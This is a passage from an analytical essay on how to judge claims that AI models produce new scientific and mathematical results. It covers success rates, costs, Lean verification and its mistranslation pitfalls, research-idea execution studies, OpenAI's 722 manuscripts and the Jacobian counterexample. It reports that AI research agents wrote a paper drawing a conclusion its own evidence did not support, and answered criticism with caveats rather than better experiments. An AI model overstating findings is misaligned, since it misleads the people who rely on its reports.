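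Publishing the failures also shows how much expert time the successes took. Feng and colleagues point out that experts spend hours on wrong answers and literature searches, and that people leave out these hours when they argue that AI speeds up science by citing cases where a model was faster than a person would have been. In Feng and colleagues' project, those hours went into 212 answers, of which four were new. Their own experts judged that none of the four would be enough for a research paper by itself.

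### Two of 68, or five

In FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the budget, at $300 per conjecture, as well as the list of conjectures. Lean checked every proof, so nobody had to choose among plausible answers. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the benchmark run would give a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10% for its success rate. This interval is wide, but none can be calculated from a list of announced successes.

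Adamczewski and Bloom excluded a third conjecture, problem 1, from Astra's score after recalculating the costs. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers' software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra therefore worked with nearly twice the intended budget and disproved the conjecture at a true cost of $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work by the wrong budget display, but the $300 rule at least gave the researchers a reason to exclude a success.

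They reported their further attempts separately. Including the benchmark run, the five resolved conjectures had these results:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Almost any single attempt at problem 74 or 126 would have given the same result. But if someone had tried problems 548 and 571 once each, both attempts would probably have failed. Of the 63 conjectures Astra never resolved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total. Astra may still be able to resolve a few of these, since three attempts in a row will fail about 30% of the time even if each has a one-in-three chance of success.

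According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. That is about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved overall and $10,000 for each of the two solved in the benchmark run. An announcement that Astra had solved five famous problems would have been true, but it would have omitted the 172 failures and the cost.

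A fixed list doesn't remove every kind of selection. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, so 3% isn't Astra's rate on Erdős problems in general. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier agent that ran on all 353 Erdős statements volunteers had formalized by then and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The similar percentages don't show that the systems were equally capable, because the earlier list was easier and included variants and parts of problems. Full reporting by one team also doesn't cover other teams' attempts. Epoch AI's benchmark page separately lists solutions from elsewhere, including many from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs, but that list doesn't show how many attempts failed.

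### When the number of attempts doesn't matter

Unreported failures do little to weaken an existence claim if the proof behind it has passed a reliable check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that results like the solution of the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, "function as an existence proof".

Researchers who search a few thousand outputs for a proof will find one only if the model was already fairly likely to write one. Random typing wouldn't produce a proof of several pages in any feasible number of attempts, even though many different texts can prove the same theorem. A random typist with 30 keys has a chance of less than one in 10¹⁴⁷ of typing a given line of 100 characters.

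Poems and research ideas have no objective check, so selecting the best-rated outputs also selects for judges' mistakes. The highest-scoring idea in a large pool is probably a good one that also had generous reviewers, so its score will usually fall when new reviewers read it. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing outputs with one group of judges and scoring them with another, as Si and colleagues did, and Köbis and Mossink. Using separate groups doesn't correct for errors that both groups tend to make.

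Even in mathematics, calculating a success rate requires the total number of attempts, and a fair comparison requires the same selection on both sides. Köbis and Mossink's second experiment shows how hard equal selection is to arrange, because the poets had already chosen which drafts to publish before the researchers took poems from a collection. Comparing a random GPT-2 poem with a published one is therefore also unfair, but in the human poet's favour.

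### Does the selector share the credit?

When a person picks a poem from a model's output, the model still wrote the words. If the poem doesn't restate existing work, it is a counterexample to the view that models can only restate, and human selection alone doesn't change that.

A selector who picks one text out of N contributes at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. That is about 12 bits for one text out of 4,000 and about 20 for one out of a million. Writing even a short poem takes many more choices than that. But even a single bit can be decisive. A mathematician who tells a model which of two strategies to pursue contributes only one bit but may supply the main insight.

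Repeated feedback is a much larger human contribution than selecting outputs. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months shaping GPT-4 into a poet without changing its weights. In each session they introduced a poetic principle, asked for drafts, criticised them in detail and asked for revisions, and the model summarised the principle for later sessions. Fifty humanities students and graduates then read three of its poems and three by well-known poets. They labelled 52% of the AI poems and 54% of the human ones as human. The result is evidence of what GPT-4 can do with three teachers, and it would be hard to tell which qualities of the poems came from the model and which from the teachers.

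A poet who throws away nineteen drafts and keeps the twentieth gets credit for both the draft and the decision. When a person makes that decision for a model, the model deserves credit for the poem but hasn't shown that it can recognise a good one. In Si and colleagues' study, the model chose among its own proposals, but the proposals picked by hand scored higher overall. This problem hardly arises in the FrontierMath runs, because Lean, rather than a person's taste, determined whether each proof was accepted. For poems, researchers could publish everything the model generated alongside the chosen ones, so that readers could judge how much the selection contributed.

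## New results that turn out to be wrong

An output can be false even if it is absent from the literature and the training data and is reported with an honest count of failed attempts. False claims are more likely than true ones to be new, because simple claims that are true and useful have often been published already, while authors and referees have often dropped false ones before publication. For example, a faulty proof with its own peculiar mistake is almost certainly new, whereas a short correct proof that settles an old question may well be in a forgotten paper.

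Using a literature search to remove published results can raise the share of errors among those that remain. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are wrong, 30 are right but already published, and 10 are right and new. A perfect search removes the 30 published answers and leaves 70, of which 60 are wrong, so the share of errors rises from 60% to 86%. Anyone who takes "not found in the literature" as a sign of quality will be misled.

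### Scoring originality and quality together

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine originality and quality in one score. They measure originality, o, as the fraction of a text's runs of n words that never occur in the model's training data. They could check this because they used models whose training data are public. Quality, q, is a mark from GPT-4o for how well the text does its task, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

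N = 2oq / (o + q)

Two invented texts show how it works:

- Text A: o = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so N = 0.18 (ordinary average 0.50)
- Text B: o = 0.5 and q = 0.6, so N = 0.55 (ordinary average 0.55)

Text A scores much higher on originality alone and nearly the same on the ordinary average. Its harmonic mean is much lower, because a low value on either measure pulls the harmonic mean down.

Real texts can also score high on originality but low on quality. In one task, models wrote a single line of poetry following an instruction, and the researchers compared the results with human-written lines. For Pythia-6.9B, which had no tuning after pretraining, 71% of the six-word runs were unseen, compared with 52% for the human lines. But the model's lines scored lower on quality (0.44 against 0.63) and on the combined measure of originality and quality (0.46 against 0.59).

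Lines written by OLMo-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, got a higher combined score than the human lines because they were of nearly the same quality and had many more unseen runs. On a task about solving practical problems with everyday objects, the model's solutions scored lower than the human ones, mainly because their quality was 0.62 against 0.91.

Padmakumar and colleagues also raised one model's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 2.0. Originality kept rising, but the combined score rose and then fell as the text got worse. This looks like the trade-off that Cropley assumed when he derived his ceiling on machine creativity, but it held for a fixed model under different settings. On the poetry task, tuning OLMo-7B raised originality from 0.57 to 0.87 and quality from 0.39 to 0.62, so greater originality does not always mean lower quality.

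GPT-4o's marks correlated only moderately with human judges' marks (0.53 to 0.62), and the models were small even for 2025. Originality here means unusual wording, and quality means criteria such as coherence, grammar and following the instruction, so a fluent false statement could score well on both. The formula suits poems and stories better than proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

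### Research ideas after 100 hours of work

Someone has to try a research idea to find out whether it is good. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out proposals from their 2024 study, in which blind reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. They asked each researcher which topics they preferred, then randomly assigned them an anonymous idea from one of those topics. Forty-three researchers finished the work, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas.

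Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They spent 103 hours on average, 113 on the human ideas and 94 on the AI ideas. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and their code. The average scores before and after the work, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

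| Score | Human ideas | Change | AI ideas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures in the first round but lower on all four in the second. The study's evidence is much stronger for the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores, which was significant on every measure (p between 0.001 and 0.025), than for the rest of this reversal. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain the larger drop, because the same reviewers judged both kinds of project.

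The human ideas' final lead is much less certain. With one average score per idea, none of the four differences after the projects were carried out is statistically significant (p between 0.18 and 0.59). If all 181 reviews count as separate data points, the human ideas lead significantly on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but still not on novelty. That calculation overstates the certainty, because four or five reviews of the same project provide little information about other projects. Si and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

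The data don't show that the two groups ended up equal either. For novelty, the published p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly an AI lead of 0.5 points to a human lead of 0.8. The AI ideas' original lead of 0.87 lies outside this interval, so the lead most likely at least shrank, but the study was too small to show which group came out ahead.

The researchers assigned ideas at random within topics, and the 24 executed AI ideas had started at about the same novelty score as the AI ideas in the full 2024 study. If they had picked the AI ideas for their high scores, those scores would have fallen anyway, because lucky first scores tend not to repeat.

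Some of the fall came from practical changes. For six AI ideas and no human ones, the people doing the work replaced expensive evaluations by human experts or native speakers with automatic ones, but leaving out those six ideas didn't alter the conclusions. A bigger factor was that reviewers could now see results. In the first round, they had often assumed a proposal would work when they scored it. In the second, one reviewer noted that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a simple prompt asking for empathy.

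The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, since nobody had changed the core methods and weak results don't make an idea less original. A finished paper spells out what a method does, which makes it easier for reviewers to recognise earlier versions of it. That would fit the suspicion that vagueness had helped the AI proposals in 2024. Reviewers who see weak results may also lower a paper's scores on every criterion. The human ideas kept both their novelty and effectiveness scores, so comparing them with the AI ideas can't distinguish between these explanations.

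An idea's scores before it was carried out were mostly weakly correlated with its scores afterward, and for the excitement scores of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. These results concern ideas about prompting from a mid-2024 model, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. But whatever the model, a study that stops at the proposal is scoring a guess about how the experiments will turn out.

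### Two rejected papers

People ran the experiments in the execution study, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also gave that work to a model. They gave an agent, a program that lets a model plan, run code and react to the results, the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles what a model was built for.

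The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing credit. They could search the web, but the original papers were not online. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and wrote complete papers. On the conference's scale from 1 to 6, the two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The paper on personas got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark on any individual criterion. It got 2 for quality because the reviewer found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled.

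The other paper contained a plain error of reasoning. The agent tested six ways of using the model's internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", and an automatic reviewer the agent consulted had raised the same objection. The agent usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats, although it needed to design a better experiment.

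Kirgis and colleagues found that in both runs, the agents started with an ambitious hypothesis, dropped it after a small test and settled for a weaker one. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. However, the agents repeatedly withdrew claims that their own experiments contradicted, and they did not hide bad results. Each paper also had minor findings that interested the original authors.

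The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same failings, so these don't seem specific to one model. But there were only two questions, and nobody gave them to people with the same six days. The original authors had spent months on them. Two failures are weak evidence about how often agents succeed at research, but they show that a complete, well-engineered paper can reach a new conclusion that its own evidence doesn't support.

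### What Lean checks

In mathematics, a computer can do part of a reviewer's job by checking proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If someone gets a sign wrong, some later step no longer follows and the kernel rejects the proof. Authors can mark a step as unproved or add an assumption of their own, so a careful reader has Lean list everything the proof relies on.

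The kernel checks the statement as written in Lean. Someone first has to translate the conjecture into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, makes this distinction for ten results that OpenAI published in August with a Lean proof for each.

The twin prime conjecture illustrates the danger. It says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Suppose someone translates it as "for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that are at most 2 apart". This leaves out the condition that p and q are different, so anyone can prove it by taking p = q and using the ancient theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

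A translation can fail less obviously if it contains conditions that nothing satisfies. For example, "Every even prime larger than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. A formula copied from an article may also mean something different in Lean, whose conventions differ from those on paper. For whole numbers starting at zero, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, and its main library defines 1/0 as 0. A translation may also cover only an easier special case. Similar misreadings happen without Lean, and occurred among Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems.

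Even a low rate of mistranslation can invalidate a large share of a model's apparent successes. Suppose volunteers translate 500 open conjectures into formal statements, and mistakes in 10 of the translations make those problems easy to solve. If a model solves all 10 and 2% of the other 490, it produces about 20 verified proofs. About half of them prove something other than the original conjecture, even though only 2% of the translations were wrong.

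The remedy is to have someone who knows the problem read the Lean statement and every definition in it, which is far less work than reading the proof. It also helps if other people publish the statement before anyone looks for a proof, as one project described in *Formalization of Erdős problems* does for many of Erdős's questions. Models can help check statements too. The automatic reviews of TauCetiProject, which writes mathematics in Lean, include instructions to look for wrong translations and empty statements.

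Verifying a proof in Lean does not test whether the result is new. According to *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Tao solved problem 987 and verified his solution in Lean, unaware that Erdős had already solved it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They were written by the unreleased internal model behind the company's Navier–Stokes announcement a month earlier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the best-known claims. They include a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

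OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family may contain a main result together with its consequences, supporting arguments or alternative proofs, so the model did not solve 722 separate problems.

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 main results, a ratio of about 9%. This isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough and may have left out correct answers to minor questions. Nobody has confirmed that all 372 main results are correct and new, either. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

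According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, more than the three that *From Solvers to Research* mentions. Free Press Journal reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include the Riemann result, whose text people edited for readability, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

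#### The sign error

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation.

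Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) were revised or withdrawn, but this doesn't measure how many contain errors. Nobody can check hundreds of research papers in a day, so more mistakes have probably gone unnoticed, but some of the 14 revisions only made a text clearer. The withdrawals also show that the manuscripts are not independent of each other. One wrong sign led to the withdrawal of three papers, and a mistake in a more widely used lemma could invalidate more.

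Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Both may be true if the experts worked for the company or if two groups noticed the error at about the same time. Either way, OpenAI published the manuscripts before anyone had finished checking them.

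The withdrawn arguments had presumably not been checked in Lean, which would have rejected a proof with a wrong sign. According to Infobae, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, which is about 156 results if each family has one main result. Fakti reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification.

OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data at different stages of verification and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. It promised to record corrections as new versions and to keep the old ones public. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, says in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have kept the withdrawn arguments out of the first announcement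 without weakening the evidence that a model can prove something new.

#### What mathematicians made of it

Hindustan Times quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that the Riemann result would bring a human author "an instant Fields Medal". Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said the day of the release began a new era and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes announcement. These reactions came quickly and concern the importance of the results more than their correctness, which takes much longer to judge.

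Mathematicians who looked at individual papers were more divided. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be right or repairable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

The writing was uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at did better at citing other people's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. An unreadable proof may be correct, but if Lean hasn't checked it, finding out takes a great deal of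 work.

Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's query about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the creative work than the announcement suggests. However, nobody has tried to answer a question that nobody has asked, so its answer is new almost by default, and that novelty is little evidence that the question was difficult.

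The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the whole release. In a statement quoted in the *Indian Express* article "Mathematicians did not ask for this", it called the publication of so many files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. These objections to how companies treat the field may well be justified, but they leave open whether the proofs are correct.

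#### The advisory group

OpenAI had taken advice on the release from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had helped assemble the panel in September, while it was being heavily criticized for how it had announced its Navier–Stokes result. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing.

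OpenAI followed only part of this advice. It published estimates of the computing power used, but did not name the model or, according to Scientific American, release the prompts. Without the prompts, nobody outside the company can rule out human hints. Using one fixed procedure for most results makes detailed hints for each problem less likely, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's description of that procedure.

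The group has not endorsed the findings, although it said that the batch contained solutions to hundreds of open questions. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports the group's view that publication was the start of a process, and that people still need time to understand the work and connect it to what mathematicians already know. The Association for Human Mathematics points out that the group's first statement opened by advising companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models.

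Checking was still under way at the start of December 2026. Infobae reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and the model was still unreleased. For the roughly 150 results with a Lean proof, the most important remaining work is to confirm that each Lean statement matches the open problem and to search for earlier solutions. The other results also need their proofs checked.

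## Mathematical results that pass or fail the controls

OpenAI's October release is too large and too recent to judge as a whole. Individual results that drew attention earlier are easier to assess, because mathematicians have had longer to examine them. Assessing each one means asking whether it is correct and who checked it, whether anyone looked for prior work and what they found, and whether the answer could have been in the training data or the prompt. It also means asking how many attempts the model made and what people contributed.

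### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in *Nature* in December 2023, was an early and widely reported case of a language model contributing to a new mathematical result. Its best-known finding concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of n-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three different strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to know how large such a set can be. For n = 8, the largest previously known set had 496 strings, and FunSearch found one with 512.

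The researchers supplied a program that builds a set point by point, and the model wrote only the function that decides which point to try next. A second program ran each function, measured the resulting set and gave the best functions back to the model to improve. This took on the order of a million samples from the model.

The result is easy to check because any two points determine the one third point that would break the rule, so a computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs. Nobody knew of a set this large before, so the training data are very unlikely to have contained it. This counts against the view that models can only restate accepted material. But the researchers designed the search, and the scoring program rejected the bad functions, so the credit belongs to the whole system.

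AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same method to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, because it multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, and treating each 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks takes 7 × 7.

Critics soon pointed to a 1970 algorithm by Abraham Waksman that needs only 46 multiplications. Waksman's algorithm assumes that ab = ba for all entries. This holds for numbers but not for matrices, so the algorithm does not work on blocks within a larger matrix, the main use for such a method. AlphaEvolve's algorithm does work on blocks, and DeepMind limited its claim to that setting, but headlines that left out this condition were wrong. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method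 with 48 multiplications that does not need complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve also raised the best known lower bound for the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. DeepMind reported trying more than 50 open problems, matching the best known result on about 75% and improving it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were small, but the report included the cases where the system found nothing new.

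### Erdős problems 728 and 1196

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, the proof tool also used on problem 397, produced a proof of Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, while a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. As originally worded, it has trivial answers, such as a = n, which makes the two products identical. Contributors to Bloom's site had only recently worked out a version that excludes such answers, which may explain why nobody had published a solution.

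Lean accepted the proof, so it is almost certainly correct. Tao said the problem was solved more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. Because the literature contains similar proofs, this one mostly shows that a model can adapt a familiar method to a question that few people had seen in its final form.

Problem 1196, which dates from 1966, is stronger evidence. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as the set of all primes. The question is whether the sum of 1/(a log a) over all numbers a in the set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the set's smallest number grows. In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur in England, got a proof from GPT-5.4.

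Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that people who had worked on the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 kept the original wording but, according to Tao, still implicitly linked numbers and probability. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who is generally critical of the hype, found the proof "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

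If specialists had not thought of the strategy, the model is unlikely to have found it ready-made in a paper on the problem. Price, the user, is also an unlikely source because he has no formal training in mathematics. Experts rewrote the raw proof, which was hard to follow. Rewriting can hide how much a later author added, but Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto also had the solution translated into Lean automatically. The number of attempts is unclear. Castelvecchi reports that Price and Barreto routinely feed answers back to ChatGPT until it finds no errors, and that some of their solutions to other Erdős problems mostly reused known techniques.

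### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent is slightly above 1 and falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the largest possible number of pairs also tends to 1.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, it constructed arrangements whose exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. This kind of counterexample needs a proof because nobody can check infinitely many arrangements one by one. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

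The construction uses algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with points in the plane. Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, describes it as a new application of known techniques that experts either did not know or did not think of using. He also notes that most mathematicians expected Erdős's grid to be essentially the best arrangement. The model's construction contradicted that expectation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model can only repeat accepted opinion.

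OpenAI has not published how many other problems it gave the model or how many runs failed, so the success rate is unknown.

### A counterexample to check by hand

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only polynomials. The partial derivatives of such a map form a square matrix, and if its determinant is not zero at some point, the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* names Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among the mathematicians whose claimed proofs contained subtle errors.

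On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables on X. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map in full. With x, y and z as inputs, the outputs are:

- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To show that this map has no inverse, it is enough to find two points with the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term containing x or y vanishes, so the image is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

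- A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The image is again (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send this point back to two points. Tao lists a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), with the same image.

The other half of the check is the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls this calculation tedious but simple, and a change of variables makes it short. Where x is not zero, let v = 1/x and w = y + 1/x, and use C in place of z. The first two outputs become:

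- A = w² − Cw³ + vw
- B = 4w − 3Cw² + 2v

With C fixed, the determinant of A and B with respect to w and v is

2(2w − 3Cw² + v) − w(4 − 6Cw) = 2v = 2/x.

The change from (x, y, z) to (w, v, C) has determinant −x. The product is −2. Since the determinant of the original map is a polynomial, it must also be −2 where x = 0.

The same formulas explain why the example works. For a fixed C, the point (w² − Cw³, 4w − 3Cw²) traces a curve as w varies, and changing v moves the output along the curve's tangent line. Local reversibility could fail only where the line touches the curve, at v = 0, but v = 1/x is never zero. A typical point of the plane lies on three of these tangent lines (counting complex ones), so the map usually sends three inputs to it. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits the tangent-line description to David Speyer,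 who published it four days after Alpöge's post.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the calculation in Isabelle, a proof-checking program similar to Lean, within two days of the announcement. They also proved that the example extends to every higher dimension. The conjecture in two variables remains open.

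#### What Anthropic has not published

Nobody has pointed to an earlier counterexample. Specialists had studied the conjecture for decades and would have noticed one, so the full counterexample was very probably not in the training data, though a key part of the idea may have been. In a Hacker News thread started by j2kun, an anonymous commenter names a construction by the mathematician A. G. Vitushkin that was probably in the training data, but acknowledges a gap between that construction and a counterexample.

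Much less is known about how the model found the map. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Anthropic has published neither the conversation nor the number of attempts. The only detail it has given, in a footnote to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), is that the prompt included encouragement similar to that in a later project, where a staff member sent messages such as "believe in yourself".

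That later project shows what the company could have disclosed. It targeted the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. In a second session it coordinated about 60 copies of itself and raised the proven share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reports a total output of 31 million tokens and says the copies downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result already existed. Outsiders cannot confirm the company's account, but it is more detailed than anything available for the Jacobian map.

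The missing prompt matters because a few hints could have supplied the main idea. The forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation* describes how to make the same model find a counterexample again. It suggests working in three variables, looking for a map that reaches a typical point three times, and avoiding the standard ways to simplify the problem. Someone who knows the answer can easily write such hints, so finding a counterexample again with them is weak evidence about the original run. If Mathew or Alpöge gave the model similar hints beforehand, part of the discovery was theirs.

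The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports a claim by Aaron Lou, an OpenAI researcher, that an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. If so, a decisive hint from Alpöge or Mathew would matter less, but OpenAI's model may have relied on the same older literature.

### Does a counterexample show less than a proof?

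Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University and one of the organisers of First Proof, told Mashable that the Jacobian result did not make him "update my priors". He regards it as exactly the kind of thing AI should be good at. Unlike a proof, which teaches people why a statement is true, a counterexample only settles the question. On this view, a machine that tries a great many polynomials and eventually finds one that works hasn't shown much understanding. Blumberg still considers the counterexample a significant achievement, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

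One reply is that trying polynomials at random would not have found it. Tao points out that the determinant of a map of degree seven can have degree 18, so more than a thousand of the determinant's coefficients have to be zero. (His post gives the number as 1,299, but the correct number is 1,329.) The map itself has only 360 coefficients, 120 for each of its three polynomials.

This count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty. The map (x + y⁷, y, z) also has degree seven and a constant determinant, and it is easy to write down, but it has an inverse. The hard part is keeping the determinant constant without making the map invertible. Melissa Lee, who wrote the Monash Lens article, also thinks the difficulty is in finding a way through a huge space of possibilities. Schneier supposes that the model combined learned intuition with extensive computation, which is plausible, but nobody outside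 Anthropic can confirm it without the transcript.

The counterexample also quickly led to explanations. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) cites a geometric account that Andy Jiang posted one day later, also with the help of AI. Gao has since described how to build counterexamples in every dimension above two. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), by van den Essen, who had written a book on the subject, shows how elementary methods could have led to a counterexample. Because these explanations came afterwards and mostly from people, they are better evidence that the counterexample is valuable than that the model understood it.

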